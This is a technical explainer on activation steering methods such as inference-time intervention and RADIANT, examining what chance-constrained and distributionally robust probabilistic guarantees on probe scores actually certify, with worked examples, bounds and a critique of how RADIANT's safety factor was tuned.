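# What probabilistic guarantees on activation interventions certify under distribution shift

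## Activation edits, probes and what a certificate states

Activation editing, also called activation steering, changes the numbers that a language model computes while it runs. Engineers use it to get truthful or harmless text from a model without changing its weights, the parameters set in training. Most edits come with benchmark evidence, for instance that the edited model answered more questions truthfully than the unedited one. A few also come with a probabilistic guarantee, a mathematical statement that some event will happen with at least a given probability. Such a guarantee depends on an assumption about the data the model will receive, and a model in public use often receives data that doesn't fit that assumption.

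### From a prompt to a probe score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this vector as a shared memory to which each layer adds its results. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

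Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the vector for "it" can encode what "it" refers to. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-2, an open model from Meta, as its example. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head computes 128 numbers per token. Those 128 numbers are an activation, written *a* below.

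A probe is a simple classifier that sorts activations into desirable and undesirable. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

s(a) = θᵀa + ϑ

Here θ is the list of weights, ϑ is the constant and s(a) is the probe score. Nguyen and colleagues use a score of zero or more to mean "undesirable". An activation with such a score is flagged, meaning it is a candidate for editing.

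Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, fitted a probe to every attention head of LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, to distinguish true answers from false ones. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rearranged into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false. They recorded each head's activation at the last token of each pair, fitted the probes on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance. The best one classified 83.3% of the test pairs correctly, but even at that head the activations for true and false pairs overlapped heavily.

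Zhang and colleagues warn that even when a probe accurately recovers a property from an activation, the model may not use that property to produce its output.

### The basic edit

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector to an activation:

a → a + αv

The vector v gives the direction and α the strength. A common choice for v is the mean activation on desirable examples minus the mean on undesirable ones.

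Li and colleagues built inference-time intervention (ITI) on this formula. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top K. For every token of the answer, they shifted the activation at each of those heads by α standard deviations along a "truthful" direction. They chose K = 48 and α = 15. As α increased, the benchmark score rose and then fell, because a strongly shifted model tends to answer "I have no comment". Their main score penalizes such answers by multiplying the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones.

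On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Plain LLaMA-7B gained less, rising from 30.5% to 43.5% with 5% of the questions available for fitting. Putting sample questions and answers in the prompt instead gave 49.5%. When Nguyen and colleagues reran ITI on the same model, they measured a rise from 21.2% to 26.5%, using different judge models because the original GPT-3 judges were no longer available.

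In the ITI paper, Li and colleagues edited LLaMA-7B's activations along several directions, each at its best strength. The unedited model scored 30.5%. A random direction gave 31.2%, the probe's own weights gave 34.8%, and the difference between the mean activations gave 42.3%. The probe's weights are the direction that changes its score fastest, but they did not improve the answers most, which matters for any guarantee about probe scores.

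The gains carried over to other datasets but were mostly small. With ITI fitted entirely on TruthfulQA, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. Li and colleagues consider ITI alone far from sufficient for truthful answers, and they give no probability that it will work.

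ITI adds the same vector whether or not an activation needs correcting. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, argue that this degrades a model on inputs that needed no correction. They scale the edit at each token by a linear classifier's estimate of how likely the content is to be unwanted. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, use a probe that predicts the model's error. They leave the activation unchanged if the predicted error is below a threshold, and otherwise make the smallest change that lowers the predicted error to the threshold.

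An affine map is a more general edit:

a → Ga + g

Here G is a matrix and g a vector. ITI is the special case in which G leaves the activation unchanged and g is the fixed shift. With any other G, the size of the change depends on the activation. In their method, RADIANT, Nguyen and colleagues choose G and g to satisfy a chance constraint, which requires that a stated event occur with at least a set probability.

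On AxBench, a large benchmark for steering, earlier steering methods often lost to plain prompting. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the first learned method that consistently beats prompting. The method moves an activation along a curved path in several steps, with different paths for different tokens, which suggests that one affine step may be too simple a model of a good edit.

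### A running example

Suppose a probe flags activations that score above zero, and the scores of a large flagged set follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. This distribution is invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Most scores lie close to the boundary at zero, and a few lie far beyond it. The chance of a score above t is e^(−t), so half the scores exceed 0.69, one in twenty exceeds 3.0 and one in a hundred exceeds 4.6. The edit has to bring the scores below zero.

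Take a fixed shift against the probe's weights:

a → a − (c / θᵀθ) θ

Substituting the new activation into the probe score formula gives s(a) − c, so the edit lowers every score by exactly c. It fails on any activation whose original score was c or more, which happens with probability e^(−c). A shift of 1 moves the average score to zero but leaves 37% of the flagged activations at zero or above. A shift of 3 leaves just under 5% there.

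An edit that adapts to each activation could do better. If the threshold in Hedström and colleagues' rule were set slightly below zero, the edit would move every flagged score to the threshold, whatever distribution the scores came from, so the guarantee would not need to be probabilistic. But it would cover only the probe score, whereas Hedström and colleagues' own guarantee is about whether the model's answers improve.

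### Four questions

A certificate is a guarantee that specifies the event it covers, the data distribution or set of distributions it applies to, its probability, and its assumptions.

In the running example, a certificate for the shift of 3 fits in one sentence: *with probability at least 95%, a flagged activation has a negative probe score after the edit, provided that its score before the edit came from an exponential distribution with mean 1.*

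If an answer involves ten flagged activations and all ten must end below zero, the probability drops to 60%, assuming the ten scores are independent. Without that assumption, the guarantee falls to 50%, because the failures might fall on different activations in different answers. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, the same shift succeeds on 78% of flagged activations instead of 95%. A 95% guarantee for every exponential distribution with a mean of up to 2 would need a shift of 6. Raising the original guarantee to 99% increases the required shift from 3 to 4.6. The guarantee gives no probability that the answer is harmless, because it doesn't connect the probe score to the text.

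Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) give a typical certificate in *Lumos*, a programming language for specifying probabilistic guarantees: a model's response to a prompt drawn from a specified distribution of harm-eliciting prompts is safe with probability at least 0.99. To check it, they draw prompts independently from that distribution, count the safe responses, and use the count to compute a confidence interval for the true probability of a safe response.

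That procedure introduces a second probability, which is easy to confuse with the first. Suppose the model responds safely to 299 sampled prompts in a row. If its true rate of safe responses were below 0.99, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can claim a rate of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The 95% accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and is separate from the 0.99 bound on the model's rate of safe responses.

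Certificates also differ in their source of randomness. *Lumos* draws prompts at random, whereas *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the prompt and considers the probability that a model that samples its tokens will produce a harmful output. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length, so computing this probability exactly is infeasible, and the certificate gives a lower and an upper bound instead. For a well-behaved model, plain sampling tends to give a lower bound of zero because harmful outputs hardly ever appear in the sample.

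Hedström and colleagues give a probabilistic guarantee of a gain in performance. They try several thresholds on a calibration set, the examples used to compute the edit or its guarantee, and keep a threshold only if the measured gain exceeds a margin for sampling error. If none does, they do not steer. Assuming independent samples from one distribution, they state that the chosen threshold brings a real improvement with probability at least 1 − δ, with δ set to 0.01. A model can satisfy this guarantee and still get many individual answers wrong. Conformal methods, which calibrate a decision rule on past outputs, typically rest on the weaker assumption of exchangeability, meaning that reordering the past and future examples would not change their joint distribution.

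### Three kinds of shift and a hostile user

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a certificate is based on and the data the model receives in use. Here, x is the activation, y indicates whether the case is truly harmful, p is the calibration distribution, and q is the distribution in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift.

| What changes | What stays the same | Usual name |
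|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, q(x) ≠ p(x) | The relation to harm, q(y given x) = p(y given x) | Covariate shift |
| The share of harmful cases, q(y) ≠ p(y) | What each class looks like, q(x given y) = p(x given y) | Label shift, or prior probability shift |
| The relation to harm, q(y given x) ≠ p(y given x) | The mix of inputs, q(x) = p(x) | Concept shift |

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives everyday examples of each kind of shift. In covariate shift, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons of them. In label shift, a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, the word for a soft drink varies across the United States.

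Each of the three undermines the statement about the shift of 3 in a different way. Suppose users start writing in a language that the calibration prompts did not include, and the mean flagged score rises to 2. The failure rate then rises from 5% to 22%, and anyone who records the scores can see the increase.

An increase in the share of harmful cases has a subtler effect. Flagged activations include both real harm and false alarms, and the proportion of real harm among them rises. If the scores in both groups follow the same exponential distribution, the 5% failure rate still holds, though the numbers of flagged activations and failures both grow. If harmful cases score higher, the failure rate rises too.

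If the relation between activations and harm changes, the probe's scores can stay exactly the same. The certificate then remains true and every check on the scores passes, even though the probe no longer tracks harm. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which all cats are labelled "dogs" overnight but the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. It concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the new data relates to the old.

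All of this assumes that inputs come from some distribution, even if it is a new one. A hostile user instead chooses the input, often after watching how the system responds. In the running example, someone who tries prompts at random and can tell when the edit has failed needs about twenty flagged activations, on average, to find a score above 3. That person can then keep sending the same prompt, which raises the failure rate from 5% to 100%.

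A guarantee based on sampled adversarial prompts applies only to the distribution they were drawn from. Chaudhary and colleagues certify, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompt distributions. This is a useful warning, but the tester chose those distributions, and an attacker can use prompts from outside them.

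A guarantee against a hostile user has to hold for every prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, construct one for chatbots that should stay on a single topic. They train a second, smaller model on on-topic text only and never show it the user's prompt. The system releases a response only if the main model's probability for it does not exceed the second model's by more than a set factor per token. After a fixed number of rejected attempts, it declines to answer. Because the second model's probability does not depend on the prompt, the resulting cap on the chance of any particular response holds for every prompt. Each cap covers only one response, and nobody can list all the forbidden responses and add up their chances, so Emde and colleagues evaluate the caps on a finite collection of off-topic texts.

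For the fixed shift in the running example, the equivalent would be a limit on the probe score any prompt can produce. An exponential distribution has no upper limit, so no value of c would be large enough.

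## Chance constraints on an activation edit

The running example involved a small chance-constrained problem: find the smallest shift c that brings a flagged activation below zero with probability at least 95%. RADIANT solves a larger version for each attention head, with a matrix and a vector in place of c. Its formula for the failure probability assumes that flagged activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), but they cannot. Its developers then chose the strength of the edit by benchmark score, so the failure probability in the formula is no longer a risk level that they chose.

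### Chance-constrained programming

Demand for heating oil depends on the weather, and in the 1950s Standard Oil of New Jersey had to schedule production and storage without knowing that demand. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, developed a planning method for the problem. A later review, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recalls that the first attempt was a game against nature, in which the plan had to withstand the worst weather allowed by the rules. That seemed wrong for weather, which is not a "clairvoyant malevolent competitor". It also didn't fit the company's record. The policy was to meet all demand, but on several occasions the company had been unable to. The planners wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", and they wrote it as a chance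 constraint:

P( f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − γ

Here x is the decision, ξ stands for the random quantities, and f is positive when something goes wrong, such as demand exceeding supply. The tolerance γ is the highest failure probability the constraint allows. With γ = 5%, the constraint requires the 95th percentile of f to be zero or less.

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, extended the method to decision rules, which a planner fixes in advance and applies once the random quantities are known. The 1972 review sorts these rules by how they use that information. A zero-order rule gives the same decision whatever happens, and a linear rule multiplies the observed values by a matrix and adds a constant. Among activation edits, ITI's fixed shift is a zero-order rule, and RADIANT's affine map is a linear one.

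A planner with several requirements can impose a separate chance constraint on each, or a joint constraint on all of them. András Prékopa developed much of the theory of joint constraints for dependent random quantities. RADIANT uses a separate constraint for each head, so a tolerance of 5% applies to a single head. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, get a joint guarantee from separate ones by adding up the individual tolerances. For a layer of 32 heads, 32 tolerances of 5% add up to 160%, which guarantees nothing. A 5% tolerance for the whole layer would need about 0.16% per head.

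Chance constraints are hard to handle in general. Geng and Xie note that checking a proposed decision can require an integral over many variables. The set of acceptable decisions is also often non-convex, so a mixture of two acceptable decisions can be unacceptable, which makes the best one hard to find. An individual constraint on Gaussian data avoids both difficulties, and Geng and Xie suggest it may be the only case that is easy to solve. They credit Kataoka with solving it in 1963. Prékopa showed that constraints are also convex for log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and the exponential, but the probabilities may still be hard to compute.

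The theory that Geng and Xie survey also assumes that the random quantities always follow the same distribution, though the planner doesn't need to know what it is.

### How RADIANT decides what to edit

RADIANT begins with a linear probe for each head. The usual way to train such a probe uses a logarithmic loss, under which a confident mistake can cost any amount. Nguyen and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two error rates instead:

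FPR + α · FNR

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of desirable examples that the probe flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of undesirable ones it misses. A weight α above 1 penalizes a missed case more than a false alarm. This α is unrelated to the α that sets the strength of ITI's shift.

Both rates change in jumps as the probe's boundary passes an example, so training has no slope to follow. The method therefore smooths them with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises from 0 to 1 as the probe score s increases. The smoothed FPR is the average of the sigmoid over desirable examples, and the smoothed FNR is the average of one minus the sigmoid over undesirable examples.

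No single example can dominate this loss, so the boundary can move far into the region of desirable examples to catch more undesirable ones. The false negative rate was 2.3% on Llama-7B and 5.4% on Llama3-8B, compared with 10.4% and 12.8% for a logarithmic loss with the same class weights. Moving the boundary also causes many false alarms. At α = 2.5, the usual setting, the probes on Llama-7B flagged an average of 78% of the desirable validation examples.

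A layer then counts as undesirable if at least τ of its heads flag their activations. The method chooses τ to miss as few undesirable cases as possible, using the false positive rate to break ties. It edits only the layer that this rule classifies most accurately. On Llama-7B, with τ = 11, the best layers were in the middle of the model, between the 11th and the 14th.

ITI edits heads in several layers, and an edit in an early layer changes the activations in every later one. The later probes and shifts were fitted to unedited activations, so they may work less well on the edited ones. Nguyen and colleagues say that RADIANT, which edits a single layer, avoids this distribution shift. That is true within one pass through the model, but an edit can also change the next word, which then becomes part of the model's input, so later activations in the edited layer can still drift from the calibration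 data.

When the model runs, RADIANT changes a head's activation only if the layer's vote and that head's own probe both classify it as undesirable.

### The optimisation problem

For each head in the selected layer, Nguyen and colleagues collect the training activations that the head's probe flags. They call the distribution of these activations P̂. An affine map a → Ga + g turns it into a new distribution, Q. They look for the map that

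- minimises the difference between Q and P̂,
- subject to Q(s(a) < 0) ≥ 1 − γ.

The constraint requires the edit to work on most flagged activations, and the objective keeps the edit small so that the activation retains its other information. In this form the problem is hard to solve, so they assume that P̂ and Q are both Gaussian. P̂ has mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, estimated from the flagged activations, and Q has mean μ and covariance Σ, which the solver chooses. They measure the difference as

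‖μ − μ̂‖² + ‖Σ^(1/2) − Σ̂^(1/2)‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrix square roots, which describe how far the activations spread in each direction.

The Gaussian assumption turns the chance constraint into an ordinary inequality:

ϑ + θᵀμ + Φ⁻¹(1 − γ) · √(θᵀΣθ) ≤ 0

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The probe score is a weighted sum of the activation's jointly Gaussian coordinates plus a constant, so it is also Gaussian, with mean m = ϑ + θᵀμ and standard deviation σ = √(θᵀΣθ). If σ is positive, the score is below zero with probability Φ(−m/σ). This probability is at least 1 − γ exactly when −m/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − γ), and multiplying by σ and rearranging gives the inequality.

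The safety factor Γ = Φ⁻¹(1 − γ) is the number of standard deviations below zero at which the mean edited score must lie. A tolerance γ of 5% gives Γ = 1.645, 1% gives 2.326 and 0.1% gives 3.090.

The inequality is still not convex in Σ. To fix this, Nguyen and colleagues solve for the matrix square root S = Σ^(1/2), which turns √(θᵀΣθ) into the length of the vector Sθ. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem in which an unknown matrix may not have negative variance in any direction:

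minimise ‖μ − μ̂‖² + ‖S − Σ̂^(1/2)‖²

subject to ϑ + θᵀμ + Γt ≤ 0 and ‖Sθ‖ ≤ t

The extra variable t is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the edited score. Standard software solves the program in about 50 seconds per head. From the solution, the authors compute the map:

G = Σ̂^(−1/2) (Σ̂^(1/2) S² Σ̂^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ̂^(−1/2),  g = μ − Gμ̂

This map transforms a Gaussian with mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ into one with mean μ and covariance S². In one dimension, G is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. Applying the map takes one matrix multiplication per edited head, and the whole method increased the time per answer by 3% to 5% on the three main Llama models.

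The certificate guarantees that, for one head in the selected layer, an activation drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the flagged training activations has a negative probe score after the edit with probability at least 1 − γ. This chance constraint applies to a probe score, whereas *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies one to the text, limiting how often accepted answers contain hallucinations.

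### Solving the one-dimensional case

The program is easier to understand when only the probe score matters. Suppose θ has length one and lies along a principal axis of the flagged activations' covariance. The best edit then changes only the mean and standard deviation of the score, and the program reduces to two unknowns:

minimise (m − m̂)² + (σ − σ̂)²

subject to m + Γσ ≤ 0 and σ ≥ 0

Flagged scores are zero or more, so their mean m̂ is positive, and the original pair (m̂, σ̂) violates the constraint. The nearest allowed pair must lie on the edge of the allowed region. Substituting m = −Γσ into the objective and setting its derivative to zero gives

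σ = (σ̂ − Γm̂) / (1 + Γ²)

In the running example, m̂ and σ̂ are both 1. With Γ = 0.5 (a tolerance of 31%), the formula gives σ = 0.4 and m = −0.2. The edit reduces the spread of the scores and moves their mean just past the boundary.

If Γ exceeds σ̂/m̂, the formula gives an impossible negative standard deviation, so the closest allowed solution is σ = 0 and m = 0. Every flagged activation then gets the same score, exactly on the probe's boundary, with no margin. Raising Γ further changes nothing, so tolerances of 5% and 0.0001% produce the same edit.

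The running example reaches this point at Γ = 1, so any tolerance below 16% causes a collapse. Other plausible distributions collapse even sooner. σ̂/m̂ is 0.76 for a bell curve cut off at its peak and 0.58 for scores spread evenly between zero and a maximum.

The collapsed solution satisfies the inequality but not the original chance constraint. A score of zero counts as undesirable, so the failure rate is 100%. The inequality no longer guarantees the constraint because the proof divides by σ, which is now zero.

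A tiny extra shift would fix this by making every edited score negative, as Hedström and colleagues' rule does when its threshold is slightly below zero. But it would also erase all differences between flagged activations along the probe's direction. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by preventing this collapse, requiring S to be at least as large in every direction as the square root of the covariance of the desirable activations.

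In one dimension, this means σ ≥ σ₀, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the desirable scores. When Γ exceeds σ̂/m̂, the optimal σ is still the smallest allowed value, σ₀, and the chance constraint then sets the mean to m = −Γσ₀.

Take σ₀ = 0.8 in the running example. With Γ = 1.645, the mean score moves from 1 to −1.32, and the edit is

s → 0.8s − 2.12

A typical flagged score of 0.69 becomes −1.56. A score of 3, which one flagged activation in twenty exceeds, becomes 0.28 and stays undesirable.

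With Γ = 15, the mean moves to −12 and the edit becomes

s → 0.8s − 12.8

A score of 3 now ends at −10.4. The edit is close to a fixed shift, since 99% of flagged scores fall by between 12.8 and 13.7, and the scaling hardly matters any more. Almost identical activations can also end up far apart, because one with a score of −0.01 is unchanged while one with a score of 0.01 can move to −12.8. Since the probes flag most of the desirable examples, many activations that needed no correction may be shifted this far.

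### Why flagged activations aren't Gaussian

A Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has 16% of its probability below zero. Flagged scores have none there, because the probe flags only scores of zero or more. For any head and any dataset, the distribution of flagged scores is cut off at zero, even if the head's activations as a whole are perfectly Gaussian.

Whenever σ is positive, the one-dimensional edit leaves a score at zero or above exactly when the original score was at least m̂ + Γσ̂, regardless of σ₀. In the running example, that threshold is 1 + Γ, so the true failure rate is e^(−(1+Γ)). The table compares this rate with the rates for two other distributions of flagged scores.

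| Promised failure rate | Γ | Exponential scores | Bell curve cut off at its peak | Evenly spread scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 7.1% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

For exponential scores, the true rate is 1.4 times the guaranteed rate at 5%, but 17 times at 0.1%. The gap widens because the formula assumes a Gaussian tail, and stricter guarantees depend more on the tail. For uniformly distributed scores, the formula is too cautious, because the scores have a maximum and a large enough Γ covers them all. The direction of the error therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, which the mean and covariance do not determine.

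The guarantee fails for the exponential scores and the cut-off bell curve even without distribution shift, when the scores in use come from the same distribution as those used to estimate m̂ and σ̂.

Someone with access to the activations could easily check the real rate by editing flagged activations that were not used to fit the map and counting how many still score zero or more. A few thousand would be enough to test a bound of 5% or 1%. Nguyen and colleagues instead evaluate RADIANT by the model's answers.

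### Results on TruthfulQA

RADIANT did well by that measure. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA with three main models. They fitted and tuned it on about half the questions, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. All three models are small and old by late-2026 standards. They have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the newest, Llama3-8B, came out in 2024.

The comparison includes several other methods. Few-shot prompting puts 50 sample questions and answers in the prompt. NL-ITI replaces ITI's linear probes with non-linear ones and edits several tokens. LITO generates answers at increasing edit strengths and picks the most accurate. FLORAIN, from *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025), uses no probe and models the region where the activations of desirable answers lie. The scores below, in per cent, are the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate,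 the same measure Li and colleagues used.

| Method | Llama-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama2-chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.2 | 32.9 | 51.9 |
| ITI | 26.5 | 35.9 | 57.0 |
| NL-ITI | 29.1 | 36.0 | 57.1 |
| FLORAIN | 31.5 | 36.8 | 60.7 |
| Few-shot prompting | 36.1 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| LITO | 39.1 | 37.5 | 58.1 |
| RADIANT | 40.4 | 37.8 | 63.7 |
| Few-shot prompting + RADIANT | 49.3 | 44.1 | 64.7 |

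RADIANT has the highest score of any single method on all three models, and on Llama-7B it nearly doubles the score of the unedited model. But on Llama3-8B it beats LITO by only 0.25 points, or about two questions out of 817. A rate of 38% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the result doesn't settle which method is better. With few-shot prompting added to both, the gap between RADIANT and LITO is just as small on Llama-7B and Llama3-8B. RADIANT's lead is clearer on Llama2-chat-13B, where it beats FLORAIN by 3 points and LITO by 5.6.

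The ranking differed on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, where few-shot prompting alone scored 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than RADIANT alone on all three models.

RADIANT also helped models that had already been fine-tuned. Alpaca's score rose from 30.4% to 44.5% with RADIANT, compared with 37.7% with ITI. RADIANT also raised the scores of three Llama models fine-tuned with LOFiT, which trains changes to selected heads, by 2 to 3.3 points, while ITI slightly lowered the scores of two of them.

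For two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, Nguyen and colleagues list combined scores that are higher than the rates of truthful answers. The combined score is a product of two rates and cannot exceed either of them, so the two columns were probably swapped. If so, RADIANT raised the combined score by only 1 point on Mistral-7B and 2.5 points on Qwen2-7B.

Nguyen and colleagues swapped parts of RADIANT and ITI on Llama-7B to find out where the gain came from. ITI's shift scored 26.9% on the heads chosen by RADIANT, hardly better than ITI alone, while RADIANT's edit scored 36.7% on the heads chosen by ITI. Most of the improvement over ITI therefore comes from the edit. The probes also matter, since training them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss cut RADIANT's score from 40.4% to 30.4%.

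Those experiments are evidence that the affine edit makes answers more truthful. They are weaker evidence for the chance constraint, because every version of the edit used a Γ tuned for the benchmark.

### How the safety factor was chosen

To use a chance constraint, one normally chooses an acceptable level of risk, converts it into Γ, and then solves for the decision. Nguyen and colleagues skip the first step and tune Γ directly. They write that this improves the results and avoids computing Φ⁻¹.

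For each model, they try Γ at 5, 7.5, 10, 15 and 20 with four values of α, and keep the pair with the best combined score on the validation questions. They usually select Γ = 15 with α = 2.5, and all scores in the table above use those values.

Under the Gaussian formula, Γ = 15 means a tolerance of about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹. The lowest value tested, Γ = 5, corresponds to one failure in 3.5 million. A rate of 10⁻⁵¹ is too small to check by observation, and it depends entirely on the Gaussian assumption in a region where there are no data. In the running example, the true failure rate at Γ = 15 is e^(−16), or about one in nine million, which is more than 10⁴³ times the nominal tolerance.

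The search also tunes Γ for the benchmark score rather than as a risk limit. A planner who wanted fewer failures would always prefer 20 to 15, because the larger value makes a negative probe score more likely. On Llama-7B the benchmark score was lower at 20, so the search selected 15. The aim was an edit strong enough to change the answers but weak enough to keep them informative, which is how Li and colleagues chose the strength of ITI. They also settled on 15 standard deviations, but measured them along a different direction and from the original activation instead of the probe's boundary.

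The constraint is still useful for setting the size of the edit. In the one-dimensional case, it moves each head's mean score past the boundary by a multiple of the desirable scores' spread at that head, so a single number can set the strength for heads with very different scales. A large Γ also gives some protection without the Gaussian assumption. At Γ = 15, at most 0.44% of edited activations can fail, whatever their distribution, if the mean and covariance are correct.

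## Ambiguity sets defined by mean and covariance

The 0.44% limit at Γ = 15 holds for every distribution of edited activations with the same mean and covariance. Such a set of distributions is called an ambiguity set, and a guarantee over the set must hold for every member. Operations researchers call this approach distributionally robust optimisation. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to a 1958 paper by Scarf on a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

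### A bound for every shape

For one attention head, the moment-based set contains every distribution of edited activations with mean μ and covariance Σ. The chance constraint then reads

Q(s(a) < 0) ≥ 1 − γ for every distribution Q with mean μ and covariance Σ

Because the probe score is linear, only its own mean m and standard deviation σ matter. Under RADIANT's inequality, an edited score can reach zero only by lying at least Γ standard deviations above its mean. Let Z = (s − m)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Cantelli proved in 1928 that

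P(Z ≥ Γ) ≤ 1 / (1 + Γ²)

This is the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. Whenever Z ≥ Γ, the ratio (1 + ΓZ)/(1 + Γ²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The square is never negative, so its average is at least the probability that it reaches 1:

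P(Z ≥ Γ) ≤ E[(1 + ΓZ)²] / (1 + Γ²)² = (1 + Γ²) / (1 + Γ²)² = 1 / (1 + Γ²)

The first equality holds because Z has mean 0 and Z² has mean 1.

Setting the bound equal to the tolerance γ and solving for Γ gives

Γ = √((1 − γ)/γ)

This replaces the Gaussian factor Φ⁻¹(1 − γ). Nothing else in RADIANT's semidefinite program changes, so the robust version takes no longer to solve.

| Tolerance γ | Γ for a Gaussian | Γ for any shape | Ratio |
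|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.36 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 9.95 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 31.6 | 10.2 |

*Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) gives a ratio between roughly 3 and 4, which is consistent with tolerances of a few per cent. The ratio grows as the tolerance gets stricter, because a Gaussian tail shrinks much faster than 1/Γ².

The difference is larger for a whole layer. Splitting a 5% tolerance evenly over 32 heads leaves about 0.16% per head, which requires a Γ of 2.95 under the Gaussian formula and 25.3 without the Gaussian assumption.

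### The worst distribution

No better bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. Ion and colleagues show that exactly one distribution attains it. In that distribution, Z equals Γ with probability 1/(1 + Γ²) and −1/Γ otherwise.

In the running example, the one-dimensional edit with Γ = 4.36 fails on original scores of 5.36 or more. The worst-case distribution puts 95% of the scores at 0.77 and the other 5% at 5.36. It has the same mean and standard deviation as the exponential distribution, both 1, but the edit fails on 5% of its scores, compared with 0.47% for the exponential. A real head could come close to this if one flagged prompt in twenty belonged to a distinct group, such as prompts in a rare language, with much higher scores than the rest.

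Knowing that flagged scores are never negative usually doesn't improve the bound, because both values in the worst distribution are already nonnegative. The lower one is m̂ − σ̂/Γ, which is zero or more whenever Γ is at least σ̂/m̂. In the running example, this condition holds for every tolerance of 50% or less.

### Scores with a single peak

A distribution with one peak can't split into two separate clusters. For such distributions, Ion and colleagues prove a bound less than half as large:

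P(Z ≥ Γ) ≤ 4 / (9(1 + Γ²))

This bound applies when Γ is at least 1.29, the value at which it equals one in six. The required Γ falls to 2.81 for a 5% tolerance, 6.59 for 1% and 21.1 for 0.1%. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) describes the worst single-peaked distribution. At a 5% tolerance, this distribution puts 85% of the scores at a single value and spreads the other 15% evenly over a range above it, where the scores in the top third fail.

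A single-peaked distribution still has a single peak after it is cut off at zero, so flagging preserves the single-peak assumption. It is less clear whether activations satisfy that assumption before flagging. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that activations entering a model's feed-forward layers mostly have one peak and look roughly Gaussian, apart from a few outliers. It also cites earlier work on activations inside the attention layers, where RADIANT makes its edits. Those looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

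Other work describes activations as more clustered. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as many local Gaussian regions, each associated with a broad topic. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that the model's layers pull activations towards distinct regions, or basins, some of which lie along the directions used for steering. Steering moved activations from one basin to another. Many regions can still blend into one peak when a probe reduces each activation to a single score, so anyone who wants the smaller bound should check a histogram of the edited scores for each head.

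### RADIANT's safety factor without the Gaussian assumption

For the activations used to compute the edit, Cantelli's bound needs no assumption about the distribution. Treat the flagged training activations as a distribution in which each one has equal weight. Its mean is μ̂ and its covariance is Σ̂. An affine map turns these into exactly

Gμ̂ + g = μ and GΣ̂Gᵀ = S²

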